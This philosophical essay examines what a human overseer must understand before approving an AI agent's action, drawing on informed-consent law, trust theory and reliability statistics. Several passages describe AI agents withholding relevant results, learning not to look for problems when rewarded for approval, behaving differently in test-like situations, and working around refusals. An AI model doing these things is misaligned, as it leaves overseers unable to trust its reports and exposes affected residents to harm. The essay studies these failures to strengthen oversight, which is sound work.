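On this argument, an approver must still have some grasp of the act. An overseer who allows "python3 setup.py" with no idea what the script contains barely knows what she is deciding to do. The manager needs to know that the schedule changes the dosing, though she doesn't need to know every dose. If she thought it only moved the pumping to the night, she would not have decided to change the chemistry of the water.

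It gives the most support to understanding effects and alternatives, because most reasons for or against a decision lie there. Alternatives are easy to forget. An 8% saving is a reason to prefer the new schedule to the old one, but not to a third schedule that saves 7% and leaves the hillside alone. The agent has not told the manager whether such a schedule exists, so she could understand everything in its message and still lack the fact that would change her answer.

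The agent's reasoning matters less directly. The manager has to decide for her own reasons, which need not be the agent's. If a colleague recommends an efficient pump because he likes the color, she can still buy it for its efficiency. But the agent's reasoning may reveal effects that its summary leaves out. Suppose the agent found that lead readings stay low if fresh water reaches the sampled taps shortly before the company takes its samples. Those readings would then stay under the limit, but lead levels in other homes might exceed it. The manager could discover this by testing more taps, but she would first need a reason to suspect it, which the agent's reasoning might give her.

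Knowing the agent's strengths and limits helps the manager decide how far to believe it. If it does well on ordinary days and badly in droughts, she should discount its predictions about a drought. But this knowledge is not itself a reason for the new schedule. Someone who knew the agent's record perfectly but had no idea what it was proposing could have good grounds for letting it go ahead, but by the standard of this argument, they would be choosing to leave the decision to the agent.

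### Informed oversight

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has a more demanding version of the requirement. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. It concerns training in which an overseer scores an agent's actions and the agent learns to score well. The scores are useful only if they reflect how good the actions are, and they may not if the agent knows something relevant that the overseer does not.

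Plagiarism is a standard example. An agent asked to write an original story might copy one instead, and an overseer who sees only the story may not be able to tell. Being smarter than the agent does not necessarily help, because copying a text is much easier than finding its source. The overseer needs to know whatever the agent knows that bears on how good the action is, which can include how the agent produced it.

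The demand is stronger because training repeats, and over many scored attempts an agent can learn to exploit whatever the overseer fails to see. The manager's single approval does not teach the agent anything by itself. But if the company later trained the agent on which schedules its managers had approved, the agent could learn to produce schedules that look good to managers, and her ignorance about the lead would matter more.

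### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law mainly requires that human overseers be able to understand the agent's strengths and limits. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation. Providers must also enable overseers to stay alert to relying on the system too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

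Correct interpretation comes closest to understanding a particular proposal. The manager would have to realize, for example, that the 1 in 50 chance of low pressure applies to each hot day, not to the whole summer. But Article 14 does not require her to understand why the schedule is a good one. It also governs what the system must make possible, so it does not void an approval by an overseer who could have understood the system but did not bother.

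The article does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

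PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the earlier date applies to critical infrastructure, among other uses. For water supply, the 2024 text covers AI systems that serve as safety components. It is debatable whether the manager's agent would count, since it plans the dosing that keeps lead levels down but is also meant to save money.

### Whether the requirement would forbid delegation

If authorization required full comprehension, people could delegate very little. The manager already approves plans from human engineers whose calculations she could not repeat. If she had to understand everything in those plans, she would have to redo the engineers' work, and there would be little point in employing them. Medical consent also requires understanding, but it does not require patients to learn surgery.

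Defenders of the requirement can reply that understanding comes in degrees, and that an approver might need only enough to say which facts would make her refuse, and why. That amount need not grow with the length of the agent's work. The decision to approve a schedule with ten thousand pump starts may depend on only four or five facts, which the manager can think through in half an hour.

A critic could answer that this is hardly understanding, since the manager can say she would refuse if lead exceeded the limit without knowing anything about how lead gets into water. Hills would probably call that knowledge. It seems better to concede the point for decisions that are over once made. For those, the approver needs to know the facts that matter and grasp how they bear on her choice. If an approval has to hold up as conditions change, she or somebody else needs the fuller kind of understanding,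 which would let them notice that a reason no longer holds.

The reply also works only if the understanding covers the claim in question. The manager understands the hillside tank well, but that does not support the claim about lead. For that, she would have to rely on the agent's record with similar schedules or have someone test the water.

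## Informed consent: what must be disclosed and what must be understood

Patients agree to operations they could not perform or judge for themselves, and the surgeon asking for their consent knows most of what bears on the decision. The water company's manager is in much the same position as the patient. Courts and philosophers have argued for decades about how much the surgeon must disclose and how much of it the patient must understand.

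A disclosure condition requires the party seeking consent to reveal certain information, and an understanding condition requires the party giving consent to grasp certain information. The two conditions can cover different facts, even though there seems to be little point in telling people things they need not understand. Where they differ affects what an AI agent would have to tell its overseer.

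### What doctors must tell patients

According to LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, US courts had long required doctors to disclose the nature of a procedure, but lawsuits over other missing information began with a California case in 1957. The patient, Martin Salgo, had cramping pains in his legs, and his surgeon suspected a blocked aorta. The surgeon ordered a test that involved putting a needle through Salgo's back into the artery and injecting a fluid that shows up on X-rays. Salgo woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralyzed. His doctors admitted they had not explained the possible dangers.

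In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, Judge Bray wrote that a doctor is liable for withholding facts "necessary to form the basis of an intelligent consent" and may not play down known dangers to get a patient to agree. But he left doctors some discretion, because a list of every remote danger might frighten an anxious patient out of an operation with very little risk. The court overturned Salgo's award for unrelated reasons, and these remarks were guidance for a new trial.

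At the time, most US courts that recognized a duty to disclose tied it to professional custom. A doctor had to mention a risk only if other doctors in the community normally did.

The best-known challenge to this rule came from Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. Dr. William Spence recommended removing part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence later testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought telling patients this was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed.

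In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Judge Robinson (1972) held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding about treatment. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, and must volunteer all this because patients often don't know what to ask. Robinson rejected medical custom as the standard for disclosure. He doubted that doctors had any real custom about it, suspected that those who testified to one might just be giving their own opinions, and objected that such a standard would let doctors control what patients could take into account.

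Whether a doctor must disclose a risk depends on both its likelihood and its severity. Robinson cites one case that required disclosure of a 1% chance of hearing loss, and another in which a doctor was not liable for leaving out a 1 in 800,000 chance of a blood disorder. Doctors may stay silent in an emergency when the patient cannot consent, or when the information itself would harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse, which was close to Spence's own explanation. Canterbury still lost his second trial. According to AORN's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, the jury thought he had undermined his case by agreeing to another operation after the first had left him partly paralyzed.

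The UK Supreme Court moved to a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her son suffered severe disabilities after complications during his birth. Her diabetes meant a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, which is a major emergency (Dunlop, 2015, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Informed consent* reports that her doctor did not routinely mention this to diabetic women, because she thought the risk of a grave problem for the baby was very small. She also expected that women who heard about it would choose a caesarean.

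The doctor and her patient could have agreed on every figure and still disagreed about which one mattered. Dunlop puts the chance that such an emergency cuts off the baby's oxygen through the umbilical cord at less than 0.1%. Since the emergency itself has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of the worst outcome is less than 1 in 10,000. A woman who hears "one in ten" may choose differently from one who hears "one in ten thousand", although both have been told the truth.

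The court's test goes further than Robinson's in one respect. *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024) explains that a doctor must also disclose a risk that she should realize this particular patient would care about, even if most patients would not. But professional opinion decides which alternative treatments count as reasonable, as the same court held in a 2023 case, *McCulloch*. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) notes that doctors still cannot simply present the option they prefer.

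These rules mainly govern what the doctor says. Robinson warned that the phrase "informed consent" can mislead people into thinking the patient's comprehension is decisive. In his view, a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met her legal duty, even if the patient does not fully grasp it.

### Consent as autonomous authorization

In their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp start from the patient instead. They treat valid consent as an autonomous authorization, meaning that the patient gives permission through her own decision. Dougherty explains in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that this requires her to understand the action's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, along with the alternatives. It does not matter where she learned these things. A surgeon who needs an operation in her own specialty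 might already know them all, and her consent would then be valid even if her colleague told her nothing.

Faden and Beauchamp's central claim is that a person authorizes an action only if she understands the facts that matter to her choice. They also require that other people not substantially control the decision. On their account, disclosure is useful only because it usually produces understanding. If they are right, a signed form shows very little until someone finds out what the signer understood.

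The evidence on what people understand when they consent is discouraging. The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich review some of it in *Informed Consent*, including a survey of US cancer patients in trials that Joffe and colleagues published in 2001. Of those patients, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment in their trial had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not recognize that joining the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

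Consent forms may have improved since then, but a 2019 study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt found similar trouble with a simpler decision. They asked experts which facts people must understand before donating samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research. A third of prospective donors did not understand all of these facts, even after reviewing the information and retaking a test on it. The experts then saw this result, and for several of the facts, more than 30% of them were unwilling to exclude donors who didn't understand the fact.

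If valid consent requires understanding everything on such lists, a great deal of medical research goes ahead without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich point out that researchers have not reacted as if this were so. That is weak evidence that the requirement is wrong, since researchers have their own reasons to keep trials running. The experts' reluctance is somewhat stronger evidence, because they had endorsed the list themselves.

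### The unknown risk and the withheld risk

Millum and Bromwich have a better argument, based on two imaginary trials of the same drug, which has four risks (A, B, C and D).

In the first trial, the researcher knows only about A and B, and nobody could blame her for not knowing more. She tells the participant about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands her and agrees to take the drug.

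In the second trial, the researcher also knows about C but doesn't mention it. She tells her participant exactly what the other researcher said. He understands it equally well and agrees.

The first participant's consent seems valid, since otherwise nobody could consent to test a new drug. The second participant's consent seems invalid, although he understands exactly the same facts and is just as able to protect himself. A gap in his understanding cannot explain the difference, because the first participant has the same gap.

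Someone who thinks consent depends on understanding could reply that participants must understand everything the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. This requirement gives the right answer in both trials, but it is hard to explain why it should depend on what the researcher knows. If participants need to understand the risks to protect their interests, it should not matter which risks the researcher knows about.

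Another reply, that participants must understand whatever they could have learned, has a strange implication. The second participant could have learned about risk C from the researcher, while the first could not. But if an acquaintance of the first participant had read an unpublished study reporting risk C, the first participant could have learned about it too, and the reply would make his consent invalid.

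Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure exists to prevent a kind of illegitimate control. A researcher who withholds information from a participant controls what he can consider and so takes part of the decision away from him. To avoid this, she must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to be told.

She can exercise the same control without leaving anything out, for instance by explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish. She also need not mean any harm. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) describes a 1963 case in which researchers in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and described the injection as a test of immunity. They did not mention cancer because they did not want to alarm the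 patients. Their motive may have been kind, but it left the patients unable to consider the cancer cells when deciding whether to consent.

### How little a person might need to understand

The argument from the two trials concerns disclosure, so it leaves open what the participant must understand. Millum and Bromwich think he needs to grasp only three things:

- that he is being asked for consent;
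- how to give or refuse it;
- what he is being asked to consent to.

They derive this list from what it takes to consent at all. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks she asked about the traffic, his "yes" does not give her permission to draw it. But a person can lend a friend her car for an hour without knowing why he wants it. Risks and purposes are separate from the act, so she can agree to the act without knowing them.

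Shared expectations help determine what act a person has consented to. When a patient who wants a diagnosis agrees to have blood drawn, both sides understand this to mean a small sample from an arm. A nurse who took two pints could not use the patient's agreement as a defense.

On this view, most of Joffe's cancer patients probably gave valid consent if their doctors had given them a fair chance to understand the rest. Dawn, an invented volunteer for a low-risk asthma study, might also have given valid consent. She gets bored with the consent form after two minutes, goes back to watching television and later signs it.

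Millum and Bromwich do not think valid consent always makes it right to proceed. They imagine Billy, who is about to join a trial that would implant a device in his brain. He stares out of the window during the explanation and asks no questions. They agree that enrolling him would be wrong, since he probably doesn't understand the serious risks. But they say it would violate a separate duty to help people make good decisions, which grows stronger as the stakes rise. For dangerous trials, they recommend testing what people understand, so their practical advice is less permissive than their short list suggests.

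### Dougherty's medic and the surprise

Dougherty also separates disclosure from understanding but gives a different reason for disclosure. Suppose a researcher stops handing out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them. She has let the participants down, even though she isn't trying to control or deceive anyone. Dougherty argues that a person who seeks consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide, and cannot rely on consent that results from neglecting this duty.

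Dougherty then argues that disclosure and a minimal understanding of the act are not always enough. In one example, a refugee is trapped in a damaged shelter, and a medic who doesn't speak his language has three options. She can pull him out now, with a 50% risk of paralyzing him. She can wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills him. Or she can prop up the building with a beam, which would crush his foot. Using gestures, she conveys only that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

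The medic has explained all she can, so she has met any duty to disclose. The refugee knows he is agreeing to let her move him, but his thumbs-up cannot justify taking a 50% risk of paralysis that he doesn't know about. Dougherty concludes that valid consent requires a person to understand the major risks and benefits, as well as the alternatives. The medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead of relying on his consent.

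Dougherty's principle applies only when the person relying on consent knows that the person giving it is badly placed to decide. The medic knows this about the refugee. In the drug trial where nobody knew about risk C, the participant was also unaware of a risk, but the principle doesn't apply because the first researcher had no such knowledge.

Millum and Bromwich could answer that the refugee's consent is valid and that the medic's duty of care still requires her to weigh his interests. The two views might lead her to do the same thing in practice. But Dougherty's description is more natural, because it is hard to see what the refugee has decided about a risk he doesn't know about.

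Even the requirement to understand the act itself can be challenged. Dougherty discusses a case in which Taylor asks to surprise Cameron without saying how, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented without knowing what the act will be. One answer is that Cameron has a rough range of acts in mind. If the surprise turned out to be a punch, Cameron could fairly object that this was not part of the agreement.

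The answer works less well for an act that Cameron could not have imagined, such as stroking a tendon in the forearm so that the fingers curl. Dougherty suggests that Cameron may not have consented to this, and that it might be permissible only because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty thinks the two sides of the dispute are about equally strong and accepts the requirement only tentatively.

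Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a form of communication. As Dougherty describes their view, consent requires a meeting of minds, so one party must disclose the same facts that the other must understand. This explains why a form that nobody can follow achieves so little. But communication seems to succeed equally well in both drug trials, since each participant understands every word he hears. Manson and O'Neill could reply that honest communication also requires not leaving out anything the listener would expect to be told. That seems right, but then honesty, rather than the participants' understanding, explains the difference between the trials.

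### What an AI agent would have to disclose

A computer program may be unable to owe anyone a duty, in which case the duty would fall on the people who build or deploy the agent. Either way, Millum and Bromwich's account provides a standard for the agent's message. It should include whatever the agent knows and has reason to think relevant, if the overseer would reasonably expect to hear it. Here, an agent counts as knowing something if it has found or calculated it and could use it.

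Their two drug trials translate easily to the water company. The agent tells the manager that lead at the tap will stay under the legal limit, and she approves the new dosing schedule. Suppose the dosing will loosen lead from an unusual kind of pipe in one street, and no one has any reason to suspect this. Now suppose instead that the agent ran a simulation that showed the problem and left the result out of its message. The manager reads the same words and understands them equally well in both cases, but in the second she has not authorized the added risk in that street, because the agent withheld it from her.

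The manager cannot tell which of these cases she is in, however carefully she reads the message, because her understanding is the same in both. Whether her approval counts as authorization therefore depends partly on what the agent's records contain, so she needs either a way to inspect them or good reason to trust the agent.

We don't need to settle whether the agent meant to deceive the manager. The Brooklyn researchers took control of their patients' decisions without meaning harm, and on Dougherty's account carelessness alone can undermine consent. Even if the agent lost the result while shortening a long report, the manager still decided without it.

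The case is harder if the agent never ran the simulation of that street, although it easily could have. Millum and Bromwich would not call this illegitimate control, because nobody can withhold what they don't know. They treat a careless researcher's ignorance as a breach of her professional duty to keep up with her field. With agents, this could become a serious loophole. If developers trained an agent to report every problem it found but also rewarded it for winning approval, it might learn not to look for problems. The manager would be better protected if the agent also had to list the important things it had not checked.

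Even the short list of things a person must understand would rule out some approvals of AI actions. Someone who presses a key by reflex to clear a message may not realize she is being asked for consent. The practitioner whose agent found another way after several refusals could reasonably wonder whether he knew how to refuse. And an overseer who allows "python3 setup.py" without seeing the script agrees, at most, to the sort of thing setup scripts normally do. If this one also uploads her passwords, it goes beyond what she consented to, as in the example of the nurse and the two pints of blood.

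Broad requests resemble Taylor's surprise. An overseer who lets an agent "do whatever is needed to fix the error" has a range of actions in mind, which probably includes editing the code and excludes deleting customer records. Her consent plausibly covers that range. But the agent may find a solution she never imagined. It would then have to come back and ask her, because she usually has no wish for a new experience that could make the solution permissible anyway.

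The legal tests help determine what is relevant. Under Robinson's test, the agent should disclose what a reasonable person in the manager's position would consider significant. The rule from *Montgomery* would add anything the agent should realize matters to her in particular. If she has asked about the hillside district in every earlier review, the agent should mention a small change there that another manager might ignore.

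Deciding which alternatives must be disclosed is harder. In *McCulloch*, the court could rely on the medical profession to say which treatments are reasonable. AI agents have no comparable profession, and Robinson's doubts about custom apply more strongly to agents that have been in use for only a few years. If the agent alone decides which alternatives to mention, the manager may never hear of a schedule that saves slightly less but spares the hillside. Water engineers could instead specify which kinds of schedule an agent must always present.

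### Deciding for other people

A patient can accept a 1% risk of paralysis and waive her right not to have a surgeon cut into her because both the risk and the right are hers. The manager's authority comes from her job, so she can let the agent use the company's pumps, but she cannot waive a resident's right not to drink lead.

This weakens the case for requiring very little understanding from the manager. Millum and Bromwich can keep their list short because a competent adult is entitled to make a poor decision about her own body. The manager is not entitled to make a poor decision about the residents' health, and her inattention, unlike Billy's, endangers a whole district of other people. The duty to promote good decisions, which Millum and Bromwich treat as secondary to valid consent, therefore becomes central in her case.

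Which facts are relevant also depends on who bears the consequences. A few hours of low water pressure might matter little to a reasonable manager but a great deal to a resident who runs a dialysis machine at home. The agent should therefore disclose what would matter to the people affected as well as to the manager. The manager's position is closer to that of a relative who consents for an unconscious patient than to that of the patient, though the relative usually has one person's interests to consider and the manager has thousands of people's.

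Patients may also decline information. Dougherty argues that if a doctor has offered the facts and the patient chooses not to learn them, his ignorance does not invalidate his consent. A patient who tries and fails to understand a side effect can also accept the risk, as long as he knows roughly how likely and how bad it is. But he cannot take responsibility in this way for not knowing that a major risk exists.

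A programmer working on her own hobby project could waive the details on these terms if she knows that the agent might wreck the project and accepts that risk. The manager cannot do the same on the residents' behalf. Her employer might let her skip facts that affect only its running costs, but she would still need to know about the lead. Many overseers are somewhere in between, such as an engineer whose mistake would mostly cost her company money but might also expose its customers' data.

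### When there is too much to tell

Doctors already know more than they can usefully explain. Robinson refused to require literally "full" disclosure because he thought it unrealistic for doctors and unnecessary for patients. But he was confident that a doctor could describe the stakes in plain language without giving the patient a short course in medicine.

That confidence is harder to extend to an agent that has run thousands of simulations. Hundreds of its results might bear on the manager's decision, and she has half an hour. If the agent gave her all of them, she would predictably fail to find the ones that matter, much as a Spanish speaker would fail to understand risks explained in English. Storing the results in a file that she can open on request would not solve the problem either, because she, like Robinson's patients, may not know what to ask for.

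So the agent has to choose what to disclose, which gives it some of the control that disclosure is supposed to prevent. A doctor has to choose too, but she can draw on her experience of how patients react and on the fact that she could be a patient herself. Millum and Bromwich advise researchers who are unsure what matters to start with the facts that most people would find relevant and then ask whether the participant wants to know more. An agent could do the same and answer follow-up questions for as long as the manager had time. This would help the manager with facts she knows to ask about, but not with a risk that has never occurred to her.

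Robinson rejected a rule under which doctors would disclose only risks that would make the patient refuse, because two or more risks might together lead a patient to refuse when none would do so alone. Requiring an agent to disclose only the decisive claims is open to the same objection.

Suppose a schedule carries ten independent risks of a burst main, each with a 1% chance. The manager might accept any one of them, but the chance that at least one main bursts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and she might well refuse that. An agent that tested the risks one at a time would find none decisive and could leave out all ten. The message would need to give the combined chance, even if there was no room to describe each risk.

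## When trust in the agent can justify approval

An overseer has to believe most of what an agent tells her without checking it, even if the agent chooses well what to tell her. People rely on doctors, mechanics and engineers in the same way, and their decisions still count as their own. An overseer who wants to trust an agent like this needs evidence that it is trustworthy. Even with that evidence, it isn't obvious what her approval would add.

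### Reliance, trust and calibrated trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust people is to depend on their good will, while relying on them may mean depending only on their habits, fears or self-interest. Kant's neighbors told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down. Shoppers who have heard about poisoned food may stop trusting strangers in the shop but still rely on the strangers' fear of the security guard.

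It is unclear whether an AI agent has any good will to depend on, but calibrated trust does not require it. In Baier's terms, calibrated trust is only reliance, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes it as reliance. The water company's manager could have calibrated trust in an agent that did not care about her, and she could separately trust the people who built it.

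The difference between a promise and a habit matters when circumstances change. A friend who has promised to wake you will probably send someone else if she falls ill. Kant had made no such promise to the neighbors who set their clocks by his daily walk, so he would have had no reason to warn them if his routine changed. Someone who relies on a habit has to watch for changes that might end it.

### Believing what one cannot check

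In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that it is often rational to believe something without having any evidence for it. He thinks a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she could never follow the expert's reasons. He admits that he lacks the mathematics to read the books that support his own belief in relativity.

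Hardwig argues that someone who thought everything through for themselves, instead of trusting others, would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has time to investigate more than a little of what they believe. Experts also depend on each other. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose data alone took about 50 person-years to collect. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was arrived at. If it were irrational to believe others without knowing how they got their results, most of modern science would be irrational too.

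This supports the manager's reliance on her engineers, but it is weaker support for relying on an agent. Hardwig's experts have earned deference through long and systematic inquiry, and their peers can expose them if they are careless or dishonest. He also insists that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The agent's schedule comes from a simulation with more steps than anyone could read, so there may be no one who has the evidence for it.

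### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) addresses this problem for computer simulations. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Most scientific simulations are opaque to everyone, because no human could inspect every step in a lifetime. If justified belief required inspecting every step, scientists could not justifiably believe the results of their own simulations.

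Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that a person can justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning it tends to produce true results. They adapt this from Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good machine that makes one good cup is likely to make another, which isn't true of a bad machine that makes one by luck.

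Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. For the water company, these would be:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its predictions match measurements from the real pipes;
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether models built in different ways give the same result;
- the simulation's history of successes and failures;
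- the judgment of experts, which they consider rather weak evidence by itself.

On Goldman's original view, a belief from a reliable process is justified even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. That standard is too lenient on a manager who never asked about the simulation. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a method for checking simulations to be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

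A good score on past cases is not always evidence of reliability. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It classified about 95% of the photographs correctly, but Durán argues that this did not justify its makers in believing that anyone was a criminal, because facial features alone cannot support that conclusion. Similarly, the water agent's lead predictions might match every official sample and still be wrong for other homes.

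Besides running the simulation, the agent decides what to simulate and writes the summary, so the manager needs evidence about those steps too. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the theory to the whole process in which a person and an AI system reach a prediction together. The paper treats the reliability of that process as specific to a task. On its account, evidence of reliability includes regular audits, monitoring after deployment and proper handling of updates, as well as accuracy.

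### How sure the overseer has to be

How reliable the agent must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a good action brings a gain B and a bad one brings a loss L, both compared with refusing. If p is the probability that the action is good, approving is better than refusing on average when

pB > (1 − p)L

which is the same as

p > L / (B + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the overseer should approve the action if it is more likely good than bad. If the gain B is 1 and the loss L is 99, the threshold is 99/(1 + 99), so she should approve only if she is more than 99% sure the action is good. If the loss is 999, she must be more than 99.9% sure.

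The same agent, with the same reliability, can therefore deserve approval for one action and not for another. If the manager's only worry were that the 8% saving might turn out to be a small extra cost, a fairly reliable agent would be enough. Too much lead in thousands of homes would be a far larger loss, so the threshold for approval is higher. The threshold is lower if refusing is also dangerous, for instance because the old schedule has started to fail.

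### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has handled n similar cases without a single fault. If its true failure rate is π and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − π)ⁿ. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for medical trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%:

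(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

The agent needs about 300 faultless cases to bring the bound down to 1%, which takes nearly six years if it proposes one schedule a week. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470 cases. A threshold of 99.9% would take about 3,000 faultless cases.

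This standard is cautious, and I would prefer it where residents' health is at stake. If we instead assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, the chance that the next case goes well after n clean cases is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which passes 99% after 99 clean cases. But that assumption is hard to justify for an unfamiliar agent.

A record also counts as clean only if someone looked for faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If nobody tested the tap water for lead, 300 schedules without a complaint are poor evidence that it is lead-free.

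Real agents rarely have clean records. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when a developer has tested an agent enough. The method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. In a trial on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. If the agents had never failed, about 30 sessions would have been enough to show with the same confidence that their whole failure rate was below 10%, but new kinds of failure kept appearing.

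### Why an agent's record may not carry over

These calculations assume that the next case resembles the past ones. For AI agents, this can fail in several ways.

The agent may face a task unlike those in its record. Good performance in mild summers, for example, is little evidence of how it will perform in a drought. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the tested tasks and the later ones, but only if they know how the two differ. The manager probably won't know how the tasks differ when the weather is of a kind she has never seen.

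The developer may also change the model, in which case the old record belongs to a different system, even if the product keeps its name. Ferrario and colleagues therefore count clear version records and notice of changes among the signs of a reliable process. If an agent needs six years to build its record, it will probably change during that time.

Failures may occur together. If all 300 schedules relied on the same map of the pipes, and the map is wrong about one street, the agent may have made the same mistake 300 times. If it was right 300 times during a single cool summer, the record covers only one summer's weather.

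The hardest case is an agent that behaves differently when the stakes change. Baier remarks that trust always invites confidence tricksters, who may behave perfectly until there is enough to steal. An agent could do the same without planning to cheat. It might have learned to be careful in situations that look like tests, or it might take shortcuts only when a task is long and the reward for finishing is high. Li and colleagues point out that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one case to the next, a tester could learn nothing about the next case from past ones. Their method works because the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers see more kinds, provided the agent and its tasks stay the same.

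Even when all the assumptions hold, sampling cannot rule out a failure that is extremely rare and extremely harmful. For such failures, the manager needs protection that does not depend on the agent's record, such as a dosing limit the agent cannot override.

### How well people's reliance matches accuracy

Even when there is good evidence about an agent, people may not adjust how much they rely on the agent to match it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI assistant. The researchers controlled how often the assistant argued for the right answer.

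When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. People also tended to trust the assistant before they had evidence that it was reliable, and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes.

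The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, although each had just two possible answers. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an overseer who cannot judge a proposal herself. But five conversations give people little time to learn, and a wrong answer hurt them much less than a bad approval would hurt the manager.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants were slightly better than chance at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice. The advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they accepted about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the wrong advice. They would have been right more often if they had accepted everything. More detailed displays of the advice changed how often participants agreed with the AI but did not make them noticeably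 better at spotting its mistakes.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People who had access to it almost stopped saying that they didn't know. Rewarding them for accuracy made them rely on the advice less and say "I don't know" somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without the AI's advice. An overseer who is unsure often needs to say so, because her uncertainty is her reason to ask for a test or refuse.

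Participants in these experiments didn't have to approve any actions, so the results don't show how often overseers trust agents too much. They do suggest that people won't learn how much to trust an agent just by using it for a long time. People need to find out when the agent was wrong. The manager would soon find out about a mistake in water pressure but might never find out about one involving lead.

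### The redundancy objection

If the manager approves the schedule because the agent proposed it, her approval seems to add nothing to the proposal. Hardwig makes a similar point about belief, that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson learns that an expert has evidence for it. If two experts disagree and she sides with one only because she trusts him, her opinion is not a further reason to reject the other's view.

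An overseer who approves everything an agent proposes gives no added evidence that an action is harmless. Suppose 97% of the agent's proposals are harmless. If she approves them all, 97% of the approved actions are harmless, the same as if she had not been there. The overseer described earlier approves 95% of harmless proposals and 20% of harmful ones. About 99.4% of the actions he approves are harmless, so a resident has more reason to accept an action because he approved it.

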